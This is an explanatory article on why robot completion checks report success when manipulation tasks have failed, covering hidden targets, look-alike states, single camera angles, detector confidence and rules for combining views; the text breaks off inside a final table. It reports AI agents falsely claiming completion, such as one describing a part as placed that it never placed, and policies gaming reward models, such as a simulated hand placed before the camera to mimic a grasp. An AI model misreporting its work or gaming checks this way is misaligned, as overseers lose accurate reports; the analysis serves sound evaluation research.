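# Why robots report success when a task has failed: hidden targets, look-alike states, single camera angles and delayed failures

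## How a robot decides that a task is finished

Robotic manipulation is the use of robot arms to move, assemble or otherwise change physical objects. Every manipulation task has a goal, such as a cup standing on a shelf, and the robot or the software around it has to decide whether that goal is met. A completion check is any procedure that makes this decision, from a one-line rule to a large neural network. People rarely judge the attempts themselves, because a single experiment can produce thousands. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench* that developers typically treat an automated answer as if it were ground truth. A false success occurs when the check reports success but the robot did not accomplish the task, which can happen even when nobody is trying to deceive the robot.

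### A cup on a shelf

Suppose a robot arm with a two-finger gripper receives the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". One camera stands on a tripod facing the shelf, and another is mounted on the arm's wrist, near the gripper. The arm also measures its own joint positions, joint velocities and gripper opening, which engineers call proprioception.

When the arm stops moving, the cup either is standing upright on the board, with its base supported and the fingers clear of it, or is not. The sensors turn this physical state into readings, such as a grid of coloured pixels and a gripper opening of 80 millimetres. The completion check turns the readings into a verdict, usually yes or no. The system then issues a report, which may be a signal to the planning software, a line in a log or a message to a person. Ground truth is the actual physical outcome, known from a source the check does not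 use, such as a simulator's record of object positions or a person who looks at the cup.

An agent can report success despite evidence of failure, or complete a task without reporting it. In a simulated case from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 manipulation tasks for AI agents, an agent had to stand dominoes in a chain. It declared the task done even though its closing message mentioned that one domino had fallen. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) counts separately whether an agent reached the goal state and whether it then reported this. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept issuing navigation commands.

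### What each kind of check reads

The simplest check is a rule on gripper and joint data. For the cup, it might require that the fingers closed on something, the arm reached its shelf position and the fingers then opened. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with up to ten steps, uses a similar signal, treating an attempt as over when the gripper opens after a sustained close. Such signals are weak evidence that the attempt worked, because joint data contain almost no information about the cup after the gripper releases it.

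Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how often such a rule can be wrong. He ran a simulated two-armed robot on a cube transfer and a peg insertion, varying the position and friction of the objects so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. For each task, he kept 500 attempts that a rule based on joint data had flagged as successful. The simulator's record showed that 47.6% of these cube transfers and 31.8% of these insertions had failed. Bedi deliberately chose a simple rule and set the size of the disturbances himself, so these figures do not estimate error rates in working robots.

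A rule based on estimated object positions uses the position of the cup rather than the arm. Software finds the cup in the image, a depth sensor measures its distance, and the rule checks whether the cup's base is at the height of the shelf and within its edges. The result can be wrong if the position estimate is inaccurate. On a real arm, Bai and colleagues found that two cameras sometimes located the same object up to 1.5 centimetres apart, a difference large enough to make a cup on the shelf appear to be in the air in front of it. Their checks, which combined camera measurements with robot readings, agreed with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements.

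Such rules also tend to cover one action at a time. An arm can pass a placement check and still fail the task if it places the wrong cup or places the right one upside down. When Bai and colleagues passed the results of their action checks to an agent, its success rate stayed at 73.3%, and the share of failed episodes that it still declared complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A program in a simulator can obtain ground truth by applying a position rule to the objects' true positions, but a robot in a kitchen has only estimates of those positions.

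A trained image classifier learns to recognize success from examples instead of following a written rule. People label recordings of attempts as successes or failures, and a neural network learns from them to output the probability of success. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) describe one for a simulated house that takes 32 frames from an episode and the instruction as input. They point out that detectors of this type usually work only for the tasks and conditions in their training data, so a moved camera or a new task typically requires new labels.

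Du and colleagues proposed asking a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text, whether the robot had succeeded. A VLM used this way is a VLM judge. Theirs received a clip of eight frames and a question of the form "Did the robot successfully place the cup on the shelf?", and answered yes or no. For robot tasks, they counted an episode as successful only if the first clip showed the goal unmet and the last clip showed it met, so a cup that had been on the shelf all along did not count as a success. They had to fine-tune the model on labelled recordings, which brings back some of the classifier's weakness. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, found that a handful of recordings could produce an accurate judge for one setting, but that the judge transferred poorly to another.

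Many newer judges work without task-specific training, and their developers adjust the question or the cut-off instead. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines success in terms of contact, so an object "put in" a container must touch the container and must not touch the gripper. The prompt also allows the answer "uncertain". In simulation, the judge received contact data from the simulator, which a camera does not provide. *VLAW* (2026) reports that even a fine-tuned judge accepted too many attempts as successes when it gave a plain yes-or-no answer. Accepting a success only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8 reduced the false successes in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts. Commercial models have meanwhile moved from still images to video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu,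 2026) presents a Google model that follows continuous camera feeds and verifies a step before the robot starts the next.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent that controls the arm also declares the task finished, and it may do so without looking at the scene again. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 22 long simulated tasks, quotes an agent that described a crossbar as seated over its peg and "stable after release", although it had never placed the part.

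### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no check has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. The invented counts below describe 200 attempts to put the cup on the shelf, of which 160 really succeeded.

| | Check reports success | Check reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup really on the shelf | 152 (correct) | 8 (missed success) | 160 |
| Cup not on the shelf | 16 (false success) | 24 (correct) | 40 |
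| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The check is right in 176 cases out of 200, or 88%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a check which always answered "success" would score 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (152/160 + 24/40) = ½ × (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.775

The check that always answers "success" gets 0.5, the level of chance. (For comparison, 0.77 was the best average among the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested.)

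Someone who receives a report of success needs to know what share of reported successes are false. Here that share is 16/168, or 9.5%. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a clumsier arm succeeds in only 40 of 200 attempts, and the check is as reliable as before on both successes and failures. The check would report 38 real successes and 64 false ones. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.775, but 63% of the reported successes would be false.

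Some published rates of false completion claims are shares of all completion claims and others are shares of failed episodes, so a reader who overlooks the denominator can draw the wrong conclusion. Bai and colleagues ran two agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (using GPT-6 Astra), through all 30 tasks in simulation with 13 control interfaces, for 390 episodes per agent. Claude Code's percentages correspond to 369 completion claims, 96 of them false, and 117 failed episodes. The 96 false claims are therefore 26.0% of its claims but 82.1% of its failures. For Codex, the two shares are 21.8% and 70.9%. The figures imply that neither agent missed a success, so practically all the errors are false claims of success. If an episode without a claim counts as a verdict of failure, Claude Code's balanced accuracy is about 0.59.

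Sharma and colleagues instead measure wrong claims of success as a share of attempted subtasks, and find rates of 24% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for Claude Opus 5, both with the same visual interface. *CodeActionBench* (2026) measures them as a share of failed attempts, like the 82.1% above, but finds rates of only 15.0% to 34.2% across its three agent configurations. These rates may be lower because agents there end an attempt by marking success as true or false, so admitting failure takes no more effort than claiming success. The tasks also differ, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

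### What the verdict is used for

Often the verdict tells the planning software to start the next step. If that step is to pour tea into the cup, a false success can make the robot pour tea onto the floor. Hu and colleagues tested this use by deliberately adding errors to a success detector. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false successes cut performance drastically, while missed successes cut it moderately. They caution that their artificial errors were independent from one moment to the next, so the detector soon got another chance to notice a success it had missed. A real detector that misjudges the cup once will probably misjudge it again a second later.

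The same verdict determines whether the robot repeats a failed attempt or moves on to the next stage, as Graesser and Xu (2026) describe in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. A robot that misses a success wastes time retrying and may knock over a cup that was standing safely. A false success cancels a retry that might have worked. Retries helped considerably in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks within one try and 50% after five or more. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that in 79% of failed episodes the agent stopped with simulation time left because it reached its limit on planning turns, gave up or wrongly declared success.

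Developers also use verdicts to label training data. Many robots learn by imitating recorded attempts marked as successful, so a false success becomes an example to copy. Bedi points out that the learning system cannot detect that the attempt failed.

In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a robot's control program (its policy) to earn more reward, the judgment of whether a task succeeded can itself be the reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped rewards in both directions and found that false successes slowed learning much more than missed ones. Real errors are less random. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model that gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. A policy trained on such scores would gain little reward by releasing the toy.

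A robot can get better at a task while also making more of the errors that its reward model mistakes for success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a visual reward model that also gave high scores for opening another drawer. On a physical arm, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% of trials, but openings of the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training on the simulator's ground truth instead raised success to 20.0%, with wrong openings at 10.0%. Someone who checked only the success rates would have missed this difference in wrong openings.

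Finally, researchers use verdicts to compare policies. A check can rank policies in the wrong order because they fail in different ways, and it may miss some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that policy A succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts and drops the cup on the floor in the other 30, of which the check wrongly passes 3. Policy B succeeds in 60 and leaves the cup hanging by its handle from the shelf's edge in the other 40, of which the check wrongly passes 20. If the check also recognizes every real success, A scores 73 and B scores 80, so the worse policy ranks higher.

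### How a sound rule can still be wrong

Robots make some false claims of success even when they have enough evidence to recognise the failure. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra only the last images that each agent had received before declaring success. On 23 tasks whose outcome a final image can show, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as failures. The agents could have caught these errors by checking the images carefully. Other errors occur even when a robot applies a sensible rule, such as "the cup rests on the board and the fingers are clear of it", because the evidence available to it is inadequate.

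The evidence may be hidden from the camera. If the check runs while the gripper still surrounds the cup, the fingers cover the base of the cup and the edge of the board, so the external camera's image does not show the contact that the rule tests for. When an object blocks the camera's view like this, it is called occlusion, or self-occlusion if the object is the robot's own arm or gripper. A check that can only return yes or no will then infer the contact from what remains visible, perhaps a rim at about the right height.

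Even when the whole cup is in view, the robot may not be able to tell whether it is on the shelf. An ordinary image records the direction of each point but not its distance, so a cup held just in front of the shelf can cover nearly the same pixels as a cup standing on it. Gripper readings can be ambiguous too, since an opening of four millimetres could mean that the gripper is holding the wall of the cup or a fold of dishcloth. Perceptual aliasing occurs when different physical states produce the same, or nearly the same, sensor readings. It limits the accuracy of any check that relies only on those readings.

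A single camera angle can hide the target and make a failure look like a success. If the camera is directly in front of a shelf where a robot is placing a cup, the gripper blocks the view of the cup's base, and any gap between the cup and the shelf is hard to see because it lies along the line of sight. A camera at the side could show both the base and the gap, though it would have blind spots of its own.

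A task can also fail after the check has passed. The arm releases the cup with nearly half its base over the edge, propped against a jug. The image taken at that moment correctly shows a cup on the shelf with the fingers clear, so the check reports success. Two seconds later the jug slides and the cup falls. A side camera might have shown the overhang, but not the later fall. When Sharma and colleagues score their agents, they avoid this problem by letting the scene come to rest before reading the simulator's state. A robot that reports at the moment of release has no such pause, but its designers can add a dwell time, a period for which the success condition must keep holding before the robot reports success.

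## Targets hidden by the gripper, the arm or other objects

Most completion checks run when the robot's last movement ends, which is also when the robot is most likely to block the view. When an arm puts a cup on a shelf, an external camera may see the shelf clearly for most of the approach, but in the final second the gripper covers the place where the cup will go. If the check starts as soon as the gripper opens, its fingers are still only a centimetre or two from the cup. The wrist camera's view is no better before release, because the held cup fills much of the picture.

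Containers can also hide the target, even after the arm has moved away. Suppose a camera points 30 degrees below horizontal into a box with walls 10 centimetres high. The near wall hides the first 17 centimetres of floor behind it, so a small object can disappear from view whether it landed in the box or missed and rolled behind it. *FetchBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark in which robots fetch objects from shelves, cupboards and baskets, places its cameras so that every supporting surface is within the field of view. It still lists shelf boards and baskets that block the view as a primary cause of failures and collisions.

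### How much of the scene a blocker hides

The lines of sight that pass the two edges of a blocker spread apart behind it, so the blocker hides more of the background than its own width. By similar triangles, a blocker of width w at distance a from the camera hides a strip at distance b whose width is

w · b / a

provided that the blocker faces the camera squarely.

If a cup in the gripper is 8 centimetres wide and 12 centimetres from the wrist camera's lens, and the shelf board is 18 centimetres from the lens, the cup hides a strip of the board 8 × 18/12 = 12 centimetres wide. That strip covers the cup's whole base and 2 centimetres on either side. If an external camera is 120 centimetres from a hand that is 10 centimetres wide, and the cup is 6 centimetres behind the hand, the hidden strip is 10 × 126/120 = 10.5 centimetres wide. At this distance the strip is barely wider than the hand,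 but it is still wider than the cup.

The formula also shows which way the arm should move. Shifting the hand about 9 centimetres sideways uncovers the whole cup for the external camera, whereas pulling it back 10 centimetres straight towards the camera widens the hidden strip to 11.5 centimetres.

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the distance from the lens to the fingers stays the same. A finger 2 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres from the lens hides a strip 4.5 centimetres wide at a distance of 18 centimetres, and 7 centimetres wide at 28 centimetres. A small object directly behind the finger stays hidden however far the camera backs away along that line.

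SPARK, the system described in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026), locates each object again before acting on it. In one set of simulated tasks with shifted starting positions, the biggest source of failure was the closed gripper hiding objects from the wrist camera. A check on the wrist image then rejected correct detections, and retries did not help because they repeated the same search. Occlusion could instead lead to a false success, depending on what the software does when it cannot find the target.

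### What software does when the target disappears

If a check cannot return "unknown" when the target is hidden, the software has to get an answer some other way, such as by using the target's last known position. Robots often keep a record of where objects are, and the entry "cup on shelf" may come from the robot's own command to put the cup there. If the cup then falls off while hidden behind the gripper, the record still lists it on the shelf, and a check that reads the record reports success.

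*VLM-DEWM* (2026), which presents a planning system for factory robots, guards against this by keeping such an entry only if a later observation shows the object at rest in the right place. The system also gives new measurements almost no weight when its vision-language model rates the view as badly obstructed. This protects the record from bad data but leaves it out of date if the object moved while hidden. A comparison system called GEAR did not update its record at all. When a part slipped from a real arm's gripper, GEAR still listed the part as held and repeated useless actions until time ran out. GEAR did not report success, but a grasp check that relied on the same record would have passed.

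Software may also mistake a similar object for the target. A detector that searches for "cup" returns the best match in the image, so if the right cup has fallen behind the shelf and another cup is on the shelf, the check passes. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fetch a patterned bowl from a cabinet. After losing track of it, the agent approached a different bowl on the stove and later tried to grasp a ramekin. Software can also confuse parts of two objects. In a real-robot case from *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of the mustard bottle the robot was supposed to pick up, and the software treated parts of both as the target. The wrist camera still located the mustard correctly, but the control policy had no way to give that camera's view more weight. Both mistakes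 occurred while picking up objects, but the same mistake at the end of a task would make the check examine the wrong object.

Finally, software may infer from context that the object is present. SPARK's placement check first confirms that the gripper was holding something at release and that its jaws opened. It then looks for the object and tests whether it lies over the target. If the check cannot find the object, it counts the placement as a success. This rule avoids needless retries when an object has dropped out of sight into a deep basket, but it also accepts an object that fell behind the basket. In one of the real trials by Grant and colleagues, a spoon ended up behind the bowl it was meant to go into, where it was visible to only one camera. They do not count how often the rule accepted a failure. In a simulated experiment with moved objects, their checks counted a failed attempt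 as a success in only two of 180 trials, both because a test of horizontal position accepted an object that had not gone into the container.

Vision-language models can make the same inference without being given a rule for it. In the slip test in *VLM-DEWM*, the part fell while the arm was carrying it, so the next image showed an empty gripper. An empty gripper could mean that the robot placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up. Models without a memory of earlier steps consistently took the image as evidence of a successful placement and moved on to the next step, although the paper gives no count. Navasardyan and colleagues also report that a judge described a dropped apple as clearly visible in the bowl, although the apple appeared in none of the later frames.

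### Detector confidence and hidden targets

Many position checks start with an open-vocabulary detector, a model that takes an image and a few words and returns a box around the best match, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score fell when the target was hidden, the robot could treat a low score as a warning. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tests whether it does.

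The main experiment used LIBERO, a robot simulator. Each scene had a target at the centre (a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce) and 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items forming a wall between it and a fixed camera. Each combination of target and number of items had 25 random scenes, for a total of 300. The simulator records which object every pixel belongs to, so the target's visible pixels could be counted without a detector. A target counted as visible if at least 40 of its pixels appeared in the 224 by 224 image. Grounding DINO, one of the detectors, counted as detecting the target if its score exceeded 0.35.

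| Blocking objects | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Grounding DINO, mean score | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes where Grounding DINO reports the target | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| OWLv2, mean score | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SAM 3, mean score | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With 12 blocking objects, the share of scenes with a visible target fell from 100% to 12%, but Grounding DINO's score did not change in response. The detector still reported the target in 91% of the scenes where it was hidden. None of its confident boxes at that density overlapped the target by more than half; they lay on neighbouring items of the same category. Even with the target in full view, only 29% of its confident boxes passed this overlap test, because they tended to enclose the whole cluster. The score may have stayed the same partly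 because the detector seldom singled out the target even when it was visible.

OWLv2 and SAM 3, two models of different design, did better while the target was in view. With 3 blocking objects, all their confident detections landed on the target, but with 12, none did. Their scores tended to fall as the target disappeared, but the drop was hard to use as a warning. A threshold low enough for OWLv2 to keep 95% of the visible targets also accepted 95% of the scenes with 12 blocking objects. For SAM 3, 221 of the 300 scores were tied at the lowest value, so a threshold that kept them accepted every scene.

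Further tests make it unlikely that the result for Grounding DINO depends on one arrangement. Across nine kinds of food scattered more loosely in front of the target, its score varied more with the type of object than with whether the camera could see it. Cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera but averaged about 0.60, while ketchup was visible in 88% of its scenes but averaged about 0.39. When the other items stood in a ring around the target and left it in view, the detector reported it less often, in about 40% of scenes, so a low score does not reliably indicate occlusion either.

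He also tried comparing each detection with the target's position in an earlier, unobstructed view. This did not separate hidden from visible targets for Grounding DINO. It worked only moderately well for OWLv2, and fell to about chance when the remembered position was off by 10 pixels. The blocking objects were directly in front of the target, so a box around one of them was close to the target's position.

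The last test used real video from DAVIS, a public collection of clips in which people have outlined the main object in every frame. An object counted as hidden when its visible area fell below 30% of its usual size in that clip, as it did in 138 of 2,898 frames. Grounding DINO reported the object in 99% of those frames, and in 94% of these its box missed the object. Its mean score did fall in this test, from 0.73 in full view to 0.53 when the object was hidden. Look-alikes explain only some of the misses. In hidden frames, the box never landed on the right object in the three clips that contained another of the same kind, but it also did so only 8% of the time in six clips with no look-alike. Some of these errors may occur because a box drawn around a whole object overlaps poorly with the small part still visible.

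The study measures detection, and no robot in it decides whether a task is finished. The target was also always present, so the detector was correct that the scene contained a soup can even when it put the box on something else. The study therefore doesn't show directly that completion checks would make false reports, but the inference is fairly strong for scenes like these. If the can is completely hidden, removing it would change nothing in the image except shadows and reflections, and the detector would give the same output. Checking position as well might not help, because the blocking objects in the main experiment stood within about 6 centimetres of the target. How often this happens in practice depends on how often tasks end with similar objects in front of the target, which the study does not cover. The blockers in the simulated scenes were food items or other household objects, so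 the results are less informative about a target hidden by a gripper, which a detector is unlikely to mistake for a soup can.

### The robot's own hand in the picture

Most evidence about occlusion by the gripper comes from reports of failures. In *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics*, Chiche, Jamme and colleagues (2026) trained four control policies to pick up a foam cube with a small real arm and drop it in a box. In pilot trials, the gripper could hide the cube from the external camera at some of the nine starting positions. They excluded four positions from the evaluation, partly because of this occlusion and partly because of a separate problem with tracking a human operator's hand. On the remaining five, three of the policies succeeded in 35% to 50% of attempts. Chiche and colleagues name occlusion by the gripper as a likely cause but did not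 measure its effect, and the fourth policy, trained on the same recordings, succeeded in 92% of attempts. Success rates across the whole table may be lower, since the evaluation left out positions with known occlusion.

A held object is particularly hard to photograph. In *Learning to Place Objects onto Flat Surfaces in Upright Orientations* (2020), the gripper almost entirely blocked one of the cameras meant to show the object's orientation. The robot turned the gripper to a less obstructive angle before each new set of images, but the success rate was still 7.8 percentage points lower than in an earlier experiment without the arm, though it remained above 90%. Contact between the hand and the object also contributed to the drop, so the share due to occlusion is unknown.

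Whether the gripper hides a failure also depends on timing. When Grant and colleagues made objects slide during simulated grasps, SPARK normally detected the movement by comparing camera images, with a median delay of 0.53 seconds. If the object was still sliding as the gripper closed in, the hand covered it and the comparison missed the movement. The robot then detected the problem only from its finger readings after an empty grasp, and the median delay rose to 4.6 seconds.

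One response is to judge a different frame. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as a VLM judge during reinforcement learning and found the last frame of an episode unreliable, because the arm may cover the object or the clearest moment may have passed. The method generates a video of the task being done correctly and gives the judge the real frame that looks most like the end of that video. On three simulated tasks, the judge was more accurate than when it always received the last frame. The method also discards episodes that never come close to success, so the choice of frame does not explain all of the improvement. Choosing the most successful-looking frame also carries a risk, because that frame may come from just before the object fell.

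Their work also shows that the arm can mislead a judge without blocking the view. For a tap-closing task, they collected unobstructed images in which the arm was either near its position in the successful example or far from it. The judge classified every image correctly when the arm was near that position, but when it was far away, the judge recognised only 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

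### Releasing, retreating and then taking the image

The simplest remedy is to open the gripper, move the arm to a fixed pose away from the target and then take the image. The hand no longer blocks the view, and the arm is in the same place in every image the check compares. The image also shows any damage done as the arm withdraws, for instance if a finger catches the cup's handle and tips it over.

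Existing systems use parts of this procedure. The robot software in *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) has a command that returns the arm to a home position, and its standard program takes a new observation after each placement. After a failed attempt, SPARK moves the arm back 10 centimetres before searching for the objects again. A move of that size clears the view only if it is in the right direction, because a gripper that retreats along the camera's line of sight stays in front of the target. A designer can test a proposed arm pose by placing an object at the target and checking that the camera can see both its base and the surface under it.

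Retreating takes time, and it doesn't help when container walls or other objects block the view, because seeing past them requires a view from another direction. It is also impossible whenever the robot has to keep hold of the object, such as when it is checking whether it has grasped a cup. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, the instructions for the home command warn against using it while the arm is carrying something.

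The robots in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) could work around this occlusion because dropping the object did no harm. After each attempt, the arm rose out of view and a camera photographed the bin. The gripper then opened over the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the two pictures matched, the gripper had been empty. This is a good way to label practice grasps, but it doesn't suit a robot carrying a cup to a shelf, which needs to know whether it is holding the cup before it opens the gripper.

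A robot handing an object from one arm to the other must also judge whether the second arm has it before the first lets go. In simulated handovers by Grant and colleagues, the first arm was supposed to release a hammer only once the second had grasped it. In 35 of 100 attempts, the second arm did not have the hammer when the first let go. The researchers suspect poor grasps on the handle, and their account does not show that occlusion was responsible, but the example shows the consequence of misjudging a grasp when the robot cannot check again afterwards.

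### Checking a grasp from an image

Image-based grasp verification means deciding from a picture whether the gripper is holding something. It supplements the reading of the gripper's opening, which can be ambiguous for thin or soft objects. *Real2Gym* (2026) requires agents to inspect the external image, the wrist image and the reported gripper state after closing the gripper and before lifting, because the gripper can close without holding anything.

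Researchers have tried several camera positions for checking a grasp. *Performance Evaluation of Low-Cost Machine Vision Cameras for Image-Based Grasp Verification* (2020) tested cheap cameras installed in the gripper. Amargant, Hönig and Vincze used a household robot's head camera in *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification* (2025). One neural network finds the gripper in the image, and another classifies the cropped picture by whether the gripper is empty or holding something. They trained the system on 12,000 synthetic images and tested it on 518 real ones, of which 158 showed an empty gripper, 150 a rigid object and 210 a soft object such as clothing or a crisp packet.

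In this kind of check, a false success means that the model classifies an empty gripper as holding something. Their classifier made this mistake on 25% of the empty grippers, even though they had lowered its threshold to catch more of them. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, made it on 5%, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 11B on about half. GPT-4o had more trouble with soft objects, calling the gripper empty in 22% of the images where it held one. Most of these errors came from a black glove, a kitchen cloth, a T-shirt and a hat, which hang without a recognisable shape. Over all 518 images, the balanced accuracy works out at about 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for the classifier, but GPT-4o took more than two seconds per image and the classifier took 28 milliseconds. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 are now old, and current models may do better.

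The test was easier than a real task in that the gripper in the empty images was fully closed. With an accurate reading of the gripper's opening, a robot can usually tell this state from a grasp on a rigid object without images. Images help most when that reading is ambiguous or unavailable, but the test does not include an empty gripper that has stopped partly open.

Amargant and colleagues also suggest bringing the gripper to a set pose directly in front of the camera after every grasp. This helps the camera see a held object, much as retreating helps it see a released one, but it interrupts the task and takes extra time. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a similar check for small parts, used at a robotics competition. One of the team's grippers was too flexible to measure its own opening accurately, so after each pick the robot held the fingertips in front of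 a red table tennis racket and used the average colour of a small patch of the wrist camera's image to determine whether a part was there. The method was easy to set up for known parts and fixed lighting, but the team regarded it as a substitute for a better-made gripper, which could have made the image check unnecessary by measuring its own opening.

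## What one camera angle misses, and what more views add

A completion check can also go wrong when nothing blocks the camera. Suppose a robot has to put a ball 4 centimetres wide into a box that lies on its side, with the open end facing the camera. The camera is level with the ball and about a metre away. The image looks almost the same whether the ball stops just inside the opening or on the table just in front of it, because both positions lie on one line from the lens. In both cases, the walls of the box frame the ball.

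### Why an image does not fix distance

A simple model of a camera explains the overlap. A point that is X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the lens appears

f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A point twice as far to the side and twice as far away lands on the same pixel. A pixel therefore fixes the direction of a point but not its distance.

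A single image does contain indirect clues about distance. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the ball is 24 pixels wide at 1 metre and 25.3 pixels wide at 95 centimetres. Software that knows the ball's exact size could in principle use this difference, but a ball 2 millimetres wider at 1 metre would look nearly the same size as the nearer ball. If the camera looks down at the table, the ball's height in the image also indicates its distance, because nearer balls appear lower, but only if the ball is resting on the table. A ball still in the gripper could be closer to the camera and above the table, yet appear at the same point in the image as a ball resting farther away.

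A second camera in a different direction can separate the two positions. Suppose the ball is a distance Δ in front of the place where the check assumes it to be, measured along the first camera's line of sight. The second camera looks at the assumed place from a distance z, and its line of sight makes an angle θ with the first camera's. From there, the error has two parts: a sideways displacement of Δ·sin(θ) and a displacement of Δ·cos(θ) towards the camera. The ball therefore appears f·Δ·sin(θ) / (z − Δ·cos(θ)) pixels from where it should be. When Δ is small compared with z, this is about

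f · Δ · sin(θ) / z

With f = 600 pixels, Δ = 5 centimetres and z = 1 metre, lines of sight 10 degrees apart give a shift of 600 × 0.05 × 0.174 = 5.2 pixels. At this distance, that angle puts the cameras about 17 centimetres apart. At 90 degrees the shift is 30 pixels. A camera directly opposite the first would record no sideways shift, since sin(180°) is zero, but it would show the far side of the ball.

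Whether 5 pixels is enough depends on how accurately the software locates objects. Bai and colleagues found a disagreement of up to 1.5 centimetres between two real cameras, which corresponds to 9 pixels at this distance. An error of that size would hide the shift at 10 degrees but not the one at 90. If software reduces the images to a quarter of their width before a model processes them, the shifts shrink to 1.3 and 7.5 pixels.

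### Two apparent grasps

People can misjudge a single view too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method in which a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the clips.

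From the camera's position, a hand in front of the object looked like a hand around it, so evaluators preferred those clips and training reinforced the behaviour without any intention to deceive. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to estimate depth. The post gives no measurement of how well the lines worked. For a real robot, marks on the work surface might serve the same purpose, and a camera at the side would show the gap between hand and object.

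A judge can make a similar mistake even when it has the side views. UR5-Fail, one of the datasets Navasardyan and colleagues used, contains attempts by a real robot arm to pick up, place and push objects, with pictures from three external cameras at the start and end of each attempt. In one attempt at a task called "put food in box", the gripper never closed. In the first camera's picture, a bunch of grapes appears to be between the jaws, but the other two cameras show the grapes on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, received all three views and judged the attempt a success, writing that "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws".

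The evaluators in 2017 lacked the evidence to recognise the failure, but two of the three views given to Gemma contained it. Navasardyan and colleagues found the case while reading a small share of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol, so they cannot estimate how often models ignore a contradictory view.

Their scores also do not show that more cameras guarantee a better judgment. The best of their 13 judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.60 on assembly attempts filmed by two external cameras and a wrist camera. Gemma reached 0.95 on another collection of real-robot attempts, filmed by a single external camera. The two collections contain different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cameras, but it suggests that a difficult task can outweigh the benefit of extra views.

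### Rules for combining views

When views disagree, or when something blocks one of them, the result depends on how the software combines them. The simplest method is to have a judge estimate the probability of success separately for each view, then report success if the mean exceeds a cut-off such as 0.5. If the three views of the grapes had produced estimates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean would have been 0.43 and the check would have correctly reported failure. If two of the cameras had shared the misleading angle, with estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean would have been 0.63 and the check would have wrongly reported success.

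A blocked view can distort an average because its score still counts. Suppose the gripper blocks two of three cameras, and the judge infers success from context and gives each of those views 0.8. Even if the third camera clearly shows a failure and gets 0.1, the mean is 0.57. The software can give blocked views less weight, but only if it can recognise them reliably, and He's tests showed that a detector's confidence score may not be a reliable way to do this.

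Another method is a veto, in which the check reports failure if any view clearly shows one. A ball in front of the box may appear to be inside it from some angles, so one view that shows the gap should outweigh several that look right. Each view should return "success", "failure" or "cannot tell". A blocked view should return "cannot tell" and have no effect on the result. The check must also require at least one clear view of success, or an attempt would pass whenever every camera was blocked.

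A veto rejects more real successes, because a mistake in any one view is enough to reject an attempt. The table compares the rules on the same 200 attempts, of which 160 succeeded. Its expected results assume that three cameras each feed a check as reliable as the one in the earlier cup example, which recognised 95% of successes and 60% of failures. They also assume that every view gives a yes-or-no answer and that the errors are independent. A majority vote is the same as averaging the yes-or-no answers with a cut-off of one half.

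| Rule | False successes | Missed successes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 16 | 8 | 0.775 |
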